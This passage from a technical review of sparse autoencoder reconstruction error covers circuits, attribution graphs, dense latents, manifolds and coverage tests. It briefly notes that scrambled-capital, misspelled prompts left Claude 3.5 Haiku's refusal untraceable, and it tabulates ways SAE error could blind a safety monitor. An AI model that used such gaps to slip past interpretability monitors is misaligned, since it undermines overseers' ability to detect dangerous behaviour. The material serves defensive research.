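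A commenter on Gurnee's post suggested an explanation more favourable to SAEs. A network that suppresses small amounts of noise in each feature can absorb a random error spread thinly over thousands of features, but an SAE error may be concentrated in a few, where it is too large to suppress. On this view, the large effect is a sign that the SAE has found roughly the right directions but the wrong strengths. Gurnee replied that nearly all SAE errors should then be unusually harmful, but many were not.

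Later work mostly supports the first explanation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and moved the original activation towards them. This gave more realistic directions, but moving from $x$ towards $y$ adds a multiple of $y - x$, which removes some of $x$ as well as adding some of $y$. Removing some of $x$ has a large effect of its own.

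Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, fixed this by using the difference between two activations other than the original as the baseline. SAE errors then no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, they had nearly the same effect as the baseline, though the match was worse at some other layers. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which slightly overstates these results.

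SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size. The missing part still matters, because if it were mostly noise that the network doesn't use, losing it would do much less damage than a realistic change.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the network's predictions. These SAEs tend to have large reconstruction errors that hardly change the output, whereas the small error in the three-feature example was harmful. Neither the FVU nor the change in predictions can therefore replace the other.

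A dictionary's list of active latents and their strengths also seems to miss some structure in real activations, perhaps in how features combine. GPT-2's predictions barely change when a real activation moves a short distance in a random direction, but change quickly once it moves further. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents and found that they lacked this stable region, even when the latents had realistic statistics.

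### Editing a latent without losing the remainder

Reconstruction error can spoil experiments that test what a latent does. A simple experiment is to encode an activation, change one latent, decode the result and put it back into the network. This also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so any change in the output could come from the edit or the deletion.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the standard remedy. Write the activation as $h = b + Dz + e$, where $b$ is the offset, $D$ the matrix of dictionary directions, $z$ the latents and $e$ the reconstruction error. If we change the latents from $z$ to $z'$ and keep $e$, we get

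$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

Suppose we want to know what the second feature does in the three-feature example. Decoding without it gives $(3, 0, 0)$, which also drops the third feature. A later layer multiplies the third feature by 10, so the output might change a lot, and we would wrongly attribute that change to the second feature. The error-preserving edit gives $(3, 0, 0.5)$, which differs from the original only in the second feature.

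Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this edit may create an activation the network would never produce. The error may also contain part of the concept, because an SAE can underestimate the concept's strength or capture only some of the directions that carry it. So the network may still use the concept even if the edit has no effect.

### Error nodes in circuits

A *circuit* is an account of how a network computes something, drawn as a graph of connected parts. When those parts are SAE latents, the graph must also include the reconstruction error. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adds it as an *error node*, which holds the whole error vector for one token at one place in the network.

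They studied how Pythia-70m makes verbs agree with their subjects. To find the important nodes, they used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimated how much the preference for "is" or "are" would change if a node took its value from the other sentence. They then kept the nodes with the largest effects and checked the circuit with a score called *faithfulness*:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

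$m(M)$ is the full model's preference for the correct verb, $m(C)$ is the preference when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every node in the model is set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

In circuits built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The SAE circuits also include error nodes, which hold whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The comparison overstates the SAE circuits' advantage, because a single error node can carry as much information as an entire activation. The errors were only 1–15% of the variance, but removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for the other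 components did less harm. Arora and colleagues avoid error nodes by building circuits from neurons, which need no reconstruction.

Average faithfulness can also be misleading. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* repeated this kind of analysis on Gemma 2 2B with sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate". A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83. But for many sentences the model rated both verbs about equally likely, so the denominator, which is the full model's lead over the empty circuit, was close to zero and the score could be very large. If the full model beats the empty circuit by 0.1 and the chosen circuit beats the empty circuit by 0.5, the faithfulness is 5.

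When the researchers kept only the sentences on which the model was confident, the mean fell to 0.53. Few sentences scored near this mean, because the circuit worked well on about half the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

### How complete are attribution graphs?

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for explaining a model's output on a single prompt. The method replaces the network's *MLP* layers, which process each token separately, with a *cross-layer transcoder*. It keeps the *attention* layers, which move information between tokens. The transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs, and a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of every later one.

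The largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder with 30 million latents for the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku still had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

A *replacement model* uses the transcoder's output in place of all the MLPs. The 18-layer version chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so these were moderately hard cases.

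To study one prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add the missing error back at every layer. This guarantees that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is complete. They draw the result as an *attribution graph*, which shows how latents, input tokens and error nodes influence each other and the output. An error node has no incoming connections, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one.

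They score the graphs in two ways. The *completeness score* is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents and tokens, as opposed to errors. The *replacement score* is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. The table gives both for the 18-layer model, with a simpler design that uses a separate transcoder for each layer:

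| Measure | Cross-layer | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores are lower because small losses compound along a path. If 80% of the influence remains after each step, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps. At 78% per step, about 40% remains after 3.7 steps. These rough estimates are close to the measured scores, and they suggest why explanations of longer computations are more likely to fail.

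Graphs with error nodes are too large to read, so researchers prune them. In one example about an invented acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting reduced it to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70. People reading the smaller graph therefore miss some of what the dictionary did capture.

The graph may also describe a different mechanism from the one in the network. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing latents and comparing the effects in the original and error-corrected models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but differed by about 40% in normalized squared error, and the differences grew over later layers.

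Anthropic's researchers reported that this method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes sometimes hide almost everything. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike its training data. The method may therefore work worst on the prompts safety teams most need to understand, since people trying to get round a model's safeguards often write this way.

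### What attribution graphs leave out of attention

An explanation with a high completeness score can still omit the most important step. A method that holds attention patterns fixed shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the network moved it.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", after which the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". Researchers had already used older methods to explain this behaviour in small models.

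The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question. When the researchers asked for the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to latents active on the text of option B. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on where the attention layers attended. The researchers searched manually and found three latents that seem to mark the correct option. Changing these latents showed that they play a crucial role, but the researchers could explain only part of how the attention layers use them.

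Attribution graphs also show only active latents, although an inactive one can be essential to an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer a question, and recognizing a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers need to know why these latents were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they had to suspect in advance which difference mattered.

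## What is in the unexplained remainder?

An SAE's reconstruction error could come from features that a larger dictionary would learn, from structure that no dictionary of this kind can learn, or from the SAE's own mistakes. Adding latents would reliably remove only the first kind of error. To separate these sources, Engels and colleagues (released 2024, journal publication 2025) analysed the error vectors. A linear formula predicted a large part of the error. In the layers where they had the most SAEs to compare, the part it didn't predict hardly shrank as the dictionaries grew.

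### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used 329 public SAEs for the open language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the rest.

The first regression predicted the squared length of the error vector from the activation. It explained 70% to 95% of the variance in most layers, and less in the first and last few. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the number of active latents, generally explained much less.

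Features missing from the dictionary would make the size of its error predictable. Suppose it lacks two features at right angles. The first has strength 3 when on, the second has strength 2 when on, and both have strength 0 when off. The squared length of the error is 9 when only the first is on, 4 when only the second is on, and 13 when both are. Three times the first strength plus twice the second gives the same values, so a linear formula can predict the squared length.

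The second regression predicted the whole error vector, $e = x - \hat{x}$, by fitting a matrix $B$ so that $Bx$ was as close as possible to $e$. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in $e$, with lower values for SAEs that had larger dictionaries or more active latents. Shrinkage could account for some of the explained variance, because the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But if $B$ only corrected the length, the cosine similarity between $Bx$ and $x$ would be near 1, and it was about 0.5.

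Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the *linear error* and the rest, $e - Bx$, the *nonlinear error*. Linear error can arise when the dictionary lacks a feature. In the three-feature example from the last section, the third feature was missing, so the error was always the third coordinate of the activation, which a matrix can copy. Nonlinear error can arise when a latent is zero whenever its feature's strength is below 1 and accurate otherwise. Strengths of 0, 0.5 and 3 then leave errors of 0, 0.5 and 0, and no straight line passes through those three points.

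### Why flat nonlinear error suggests a floor

The nonlinear error as a share of the total variance is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - (\hat{x} + Bx) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a small SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the matrix predicts half of that error. The nonlinear FVU is then about 15%. If a larger SAE leaves 20% unexplained but the matrix predicts only a quarter of that error, the nonlinear FVU is still 15%.

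Engels and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held fixed, larger dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. If the nonlinear error stays about the same as dictionaries grow further, adding latents can't reduce the total error below it.

They also fitted a curve to the total error and extended it to larger dictionaries. The curve levelled off above the nonlinear error, which gives a breakdown into three parts:

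- *unlearned features*, the part of the error that larger dictionaries would remove;
- *persistent linear error*, which a matrix can predict but which would remain even in a very large dictionary;
- *nonlinear error*.

The floor is an extrapolation, and it applies only at a fixed sparsity, because the nonlinear error fell when SAEs could use more active latents. At the other layers studied, the error also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure.

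*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split to SAEs for medical text. Their error was smaller than that of general-purpose SAEs for the same model, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. So some of the linear error in general-purpose SAEs probably comes from features that a more specialized dictionary could learn.

### Are linear and nonlinear error really different?

Engels and colleagues compared the two parts in three ways. They first repeated the size regression on each part and found that the size of the nonlinear error was harder to predict. The nonlinear error therefore probably contains fewer unlearned features, by the reasoning in the two-feature example.

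They then took a 16,000-latent SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. Its latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable, measured by how well a language model could use a written explanation of a latent to predict where it would be active.

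Finally, they added each part back to the reconstruction and measured how much the network's predictions improved. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size.

The first two tests support a real but modest difference. The SAE for linear error also did badly, and some difference was likely anyway because the regression had already removed whatever a linear formula could predict. The third test found no clear difference between the linear and nonlinear parts, but it does make it unlikely that the network just ignores nonlinear error.

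They also tested the method on artificial data with known features, treating SAE reconstructions as real activations and adding one of two kinds of noise. Noise in the activations represented dense structure that a sparse dictionary can't learn, and noise in the SAE's output represented the SAE's own mistakes, which they call *introduced error*. The method's estimates correlated with these two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. This suggests that nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

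Another check, which used activations built from 100,000 random directions with no added noise, failed. The estimated nonlinear error should have stayed constant as features were removed from the simulated dictionary, but it rose and then fell. This doesn't refute the result, because real features are probably not arranged like random directions. But it shows that the method can mislead for some arrangements of features, and nobody knows how features are arranged in a language model.

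### Larger dictionaries fail on the same tokens

Errors were also consistent across dictionaries. Engels and colleagues could predict a larger SAE's error on each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a single constant. The predictions got worse as the difference in size grew, but remained good. On individual tokens, too, the linear error shrank with dictionary size while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. A researcher can therefore use a small SAE, which takes less compute, to predict which passages a large one will reconstruct badly.

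In one attempt to reduce the nonlinear error, they kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good combination of latents for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

The other attempt used SAEs on the parts of the network that feed into layer 20. Their outputs predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6–10% of its total error, so they capture some of what the layer-20 SAE misses. The layer-20 reconstruction, $\hat{x}$, predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but some of that is expected because the nonlinear error, $x - \hat{x} - Bx$, includes $\hat{x}$.

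### Noise or dense structure

Shi and colleagues describe a test on random Gaussian data that supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that unstructured noise causes the floor. The error scaled as dictionary size to the power $-0.04$ on the random data and $-0.26$ on activations from GPT-2 Small, so a dictionary ten times larger cuts the error by about 9% on random data and 45% on GPT-2. If activations contain a component that resembles Gaussian noise, almost all of it will remain unexplained at any practical dictionary size.

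The test shows that such a component could produce a floor, but not that real activations contain such a component. Shi and colleagues call the component a proposed explanation because nobody has isolated it in a trained model.

"Noise" here can mean either something the network doesn't use or something a sparse dictionary can't compress. A signal that varies along hundreds of directions on every token would be noise in the second sense for an SAE, even if the network depended on it. In his thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) suggests that SAEs systematically miss some parts of the activation space because these contain inherently dense features, which are active on a large share of inputs.

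### Latents that are active on many tokens

SAEs learn some latents that are active very often, and researchers have disagreed about whether these are real signals or artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions used by an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. This suggests that the dense latents reflect something in the network's activations.

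Many dense latents came in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had noticed such pairs and guessed that they were failures of training, with one latent cancelling the other's mistakes. Sun and colleagues' simpler explanation is that an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's strength can't be negative.

They identified several kinds of signal in the dense latents:

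- Some track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or document.
- Some help regulate how uncertain the model's prediction is, with little direct effect on which token it favours.
- Some, in the last layer, promote words that begin with a particular letter.
- Some separate nouns, verbs and other content words from words like "the" and "in".
- Some seem to track the current topic, whatever it happens to be.

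The topic latents are the hardest to label because a fixed label would be wrong for most texts. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. The researchers amplified one latent of a pair and asked a language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. When the examples came from the same passage, the model's answer was uncertain in only 2–5% of cases for the pairs that steered best, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other passages.

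Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are blurred mixtures of sparse features. Their evidence also concerns what SAEs reconstruct, so it makes dense signals in the remainder more plausible but doesn't show that they are there.

Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents in their GPT-2 Small dictionaries tracked a token's position in the text. Both seemed to switch off too soon, probably because the TopK rule, which keeps only the most active latents, dropped them when their activations were weak. Any part of the signal that the rule drops becomes part of the reconstruction error.

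### Circles and other multidimensional features

According to Engels's thesis, language models store the days of the week in a circle and the months in a similar one, and both circles affect the models' outputs. Such features have no single direction, but they need not end up in an SAE's error, because an SAE can rebuild any point in a plane from three directions 120 degrees apart, with at most two latents active at once.

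If the SAE uses only one latent at a time, the error depends on how many latents cover the circle. With eight evenly spaced directions, the reconstruction misses about 5% of the squared length on average, and with 24 it misses about 0.6%. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes the general case, in which an SAE approximates a curved surface with flat patches and the gaps between the patches and the surface remain as error.

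These gaps should shrink as a dictionary grows and covers each curve more finely. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured in the middle layers didn't shrink, so curvature probably isn't the whole explanation, unless most new latents represent something other than these curves.

A more serious problem may be that curves use up latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle. Covering the circle with more latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens of them.

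The same trade-off could affect a large SAE. Suppose a curved feature appears on one token in ten, and another latent for it would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.001. That latent would lower the average loss by 0.0001. A latent for a rare feature that removes a loss of 1 on one token in 100,000 would lower the average loss by only 0.00001, so training would favour the small improvement to the common feature over learning the rare one.

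Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes a serious problem. In their model, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that $N$ latents discover grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

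Nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in a real network. In experiments where the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features vary in strength like this, few latents may be wasted on curves.

### Do SAEs capture curved concepts?

A *concept manifold* is a curved, low-dimensional structure along which a model arranges the values of a concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found several in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including a spiral for years and a bowl-shaped surface for colours. Moving an activation along one of these structures changed the model's answers smoothly, so the model appears to use them.

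They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold:

| Pattern | Which latents are active | What a person inspecting them sees |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few everywhere on the manifold | A compact group that covers the whole concept |
| Shattering | Different ones in each region | Many separate detectors, each for a narrow range of values |
| Dilution | Many overlapping and partly redundant ones | A mixture in which no small group covers the concept |

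One study trained SAEs of five designs and examined those that explained about 85% of the variance or more. The usual result was dilution, in which rebuilding a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions. When the manifold represented calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, each active on years ten apart, and others that carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with a good reconstruction must preserve the shape of the activations, so the manifolds are not in the remainder. Different SAEs captured the same overall shape of a manifold, though they divided it up differently. But the dictionary lacks a recognizable entry for the concept, so someone reading it one latent at a time could overlook the concept even if the reconstruction error were zero.

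Groups of latents can reveal some of these concepts. Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. This recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions instead worked much less well. They consider the method a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

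### An encoder too simple for its dictionary

Some of the error may come from the encoder. For a given dictionary and activation, some set of latent strengths gives the lowest possible loss. The encoder estimates those strengths in one quick step and may get them wrong. The extra loss is the *amortisation gap*:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x, f(x)) - \min_z \mathcal{L}(x, z)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the encoder's choice of strengths, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error plus the sparsity penalty. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find the best strengths for every activation.

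*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual encoder can't, in general, recover the correct feature strengths when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. The problem arises, for example, with three features in a plane whose directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 120 degrees apart, so that $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$. At most two are active at once, so each point has exactly one correct set of strengths.

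The encoder calculates the first latent as $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$. The latent should equal 1 at $d_1$ and 2 at $2d_1$, which requires $w \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $b = 0$. It should also equal 1 at $d_1 + d_2$ and at $d_1 + d_3$, which requires $w \cdot d_2 = 0$ and $w \cdot d_3 = 0$. The three products then add up to 1, but they must add up to 0 because the directions do. No choice of $w$ and $b$ works, although the dictionary is perfect and a search could find the right strengths.

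The measured gaps are fairly small. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with the usual encoder and a stronger one with a hidden layer. The stronger encoder lowered the normalized error from 0.061 to 0.055 while using slightly fewer active latents. Its latents were also much easier to explain, with a median score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6 for the usual encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in one compact SAE design, the latents chosen by the encoder had an 82% overlap with those chosen by a search algorithm, and that recalculating the latents' strengths lowered the relative error by 0.024.

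*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the dictionary matters more. On artificial data, a search algorithm recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. It did not close the gap when given an SAE's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. This fits the earlier result that gradient pursuit left nonlinear error almost unchanged.

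Neither result rules out the encoder as a cause, because the strengths it computes during training determine how the dictionary changes. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that poor strengths can therefore produce a poor dictionary, which limits how good any strengths computed later can be. Replacing the encoder after training is too late to prevent this.

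Vafaii and colleagues trained a dictionary that replaces the encoder with repeated adjustments, which let overlapping latents compete to explain each activation. With 524,000 latents, it detected single concepts in Gemma 2 2B as well as the public SAEs did, after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the SAEs. Earlier attempts with such methods on language models had mixed results. For example, the search-based method that O'Neill and colleagues tried on GPT-2 had a larger error than the ordinary SAE, perhaps because they had not tuned it well.

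### Which explanations should worry a safety team?

Each explanation has a harmless version and a worrying one. The table covers the case of a monitor that checks a model's latents for signs of dangerous behaviour.

| Source of the error | Harmless case | Worrying case |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned features | They concern trivia | One is a concept the monitor needs |
| Noise | The network ignores it | It only looks like noise to the SAE |
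| Dense signals | They track position or spelling | They carry the content of the text |
| Curved features | The flat patches leave small gaps | They use up latents that rarer features needed |
| Encoder mistakes | Strengths are slightly wrong | A latent reads zero when its feature is present |

Unlearned features are the most obvious danger, because any of them could be the one that matters. They probably make up much of the linear error, which larger or more specialized dictionaries can reduce. Nonlinear error is harder to deal with. If it comes mostly from encoder mistakes, the dictionary may already contain the relevant latent, but the monitor could still miss it on some inputs. If it comes mostly from dense signals, a sparse dictionary is unsuited to representing them, and enlarging it won't help much.

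## How is the coverage of a dictionary tested?

Reconstruction error measures how much of a network's activity a dictionary leaves out, but doesn't identify which concepts are missing. In a coverage test, researchers start with a list of features or concepts and look for a latent that matches each one. They can make a complete list for artificial data and a fairly good one for board games. For photographs they depend on human labels, and for ordinary text they have no list.

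### Artificial data with known features

The most controlled test uses no network apart from the SAE. Researchers choose a set of feature directions, add a few of them together to make each artificial activation, and train an SAE on these activations. They then check whether its latents point in the chosen directions, using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A feature counts as recovered if its similarity with some latent is above a threshold, often 0.8 or 0.9.

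Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. They tested four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and the correct number active on average. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, although its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, did about as badly.

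In a more realistic version, the most common feature could appear in one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of the variance, so an SAE can get a good reconstruction score without learning the rest.

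TopK's results depend on $k$, the number of latents it keeps on each input. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, tested this with 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of their inputs had 3 active features and the other half had 20. The table shows the share of features that TopK recovered at two thresholds:

| Latents kept, $k$ | Similarity of at least 0.8 | Similarity of at least 0.9 |
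|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 98.4% |
| 30 | 98.4% | 24.2% |
| 50 | 94.5% | 23.4% |

Raising $k$ from 20 to 50 seems to greatly reduce the dictionary's coverage when a match requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees or less), but it hardly matters when the threshold is 0.8 (about 37 degrees). So at $k = 50$ most features still had a latent nearby, but it pointed somewhat in the wrong direction. Such a latent would usually respond to its feature, but also to other features.

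Chen and colleagues' own method, Group Bias Adaptation, assigns groups of latents different target frequencies and adjusts each latent's offset so that it doesn't activate too often or too rarely. It recovered every feature when the targets ranged from 0.1% to 50%, a range that included the true frequency of about 9%. With badly chosen targets, it recovered 3.9% of them at the stricter threshold. So this method also depends on assumptions about the data, though a wide range of targets makes them easier to satisfy.

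Both studies drew their feature directions at random. Real features are probably arranged differently, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. The experiments still show that explained variance is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found.

### Board games with a complete list of pieces

Board games allow a similar test on a real network. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used Othello-GPT and a chess model of the same size, trained on 16 million human games. They listed every combination of piece and square, such as "there is a white knight on f3", which gave 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. They then trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth of each model's eight layers.

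Their first metric, *coverage*, measures how well the best single latent detects each property. It treats latent $i$ as a detector that is "on" when its strength is above some fraction $t$ of its maximum. The detector's *precision* $P$ is the share of "on" cases in which the property is present, and its *recall* $R$ is the share of cases with the property in which it is on. The $F_1$ score combines them:

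$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Coverage is the average of the best $F_1$ score for each property $g$ in the list $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

A dictionary with a coverage of 0.5 could have perfect detectors for half of the properties and none for the others, or mediocre detectors for all of them.

The second metric, *board reconstruction*, lets several latents detect the same property. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent that detected some property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its detectors was on, and calculated the $F_1$ score of the resulting board.

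The two metrics can differ a lot. Suppose one latent is active for half of the positions with a knight on f3, another is active for the other half, and neither is active without the knight. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the best $F_1$ score is 0.67. Together they detect the knight every time, so they get full credit under board reconstruction.

The table shows the best scores for SAEs, linear probes, and SAEs trained on a network with random weights:

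| Game and metric | Linear probe | SAE, trained network | SAE, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The probes show that the activations contain the information in linear form, so the SAEs' lower scores can't be due to concepts the networks lack. The dictionaries also preserve most of the board information, but they often lack a single latent that reliably stands for one piece on one square. Someone looking for a "knight on f3" latent would often find only partial detectors, even though a group of latents could together show whether the knight is there.

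The metrics also detected differences that reconstruction measures missed. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on those measures, but the larger ones had better coverage.

Even here, the list reflects the researchers' choices. As in the earlier probing work on Othello, the latents described pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Karvonen and colleagues avoided a mismatch between "mine" and "white" by using only activations from just before white's move, when the two mean the same thing. Useful latents that don't fit the list also score poorly. One chess latent was active when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. That is an interesting concept, but the latent is a poor detector of any particular piece on any particular square.

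### Photographs with human labels

For photographs, people have to supply the list of concepts to test. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or underpart colour, and everyday scenes labelled for 80 types of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on activations from two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2.

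Their matching score resembles the coverage metric for board games, but it counts a latent as on whenever its strength is above zero. It can also match an attribute to a group of up to three latents, which counts as on if any member is on. To build a group, the method starts with the latent that best predicts the attribute, then adds the one that best predicts the cases the first latent missed, and so on until the $F_1$ score stops improving.

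Large dictionaries have an unfair advantage on this test. With thousands of latents, some will match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size:

$$\Delta\text{match} = \text{match}_{\text{trained}} - \text{match}_{\text{untrained}}$$

The untrained SAE's score rose steadily with the number of latents for both image networks and both sets of photographs, so larger dictionaries would have had higher raw scores even if they had learned nothing extra.

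After this correction, groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents. But every type of SAE trained on CLIP's activations scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations. As in the board games, the networks hold information about the attributes that the dictionaries don't capture in separate latents.

A latent can also match a concept well because it responds to something that merely accompanies the concept. For "sports ball", the four images that most strongly activated the matched latent were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball. To detect such cases, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or a spotted breast. They checked whether the matched latents switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared.

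The two tests gave conflicting results for one design, TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs. The matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while the score on edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The edited-picture test is also somewhat noisy, since latents matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed still switched on or off about 21% of the time in the bird pictures.

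The SAE clearly failed on the rare attribute "purple underparts". Klotz and colleagues found that none of the four pictures that most strongly activated the matched latents showed a bird with purple underparts. They think the photographs included too few such birds for the SAE to learn a latent for them. Another likely reason is that this SAE had only 256 latents for 312 attributes, so it couldn't have had a separate one for each. Neither explanation shows whether CLIP represents purple underparts. A linear probe would help to answer this, though it might also fail with so few examples.

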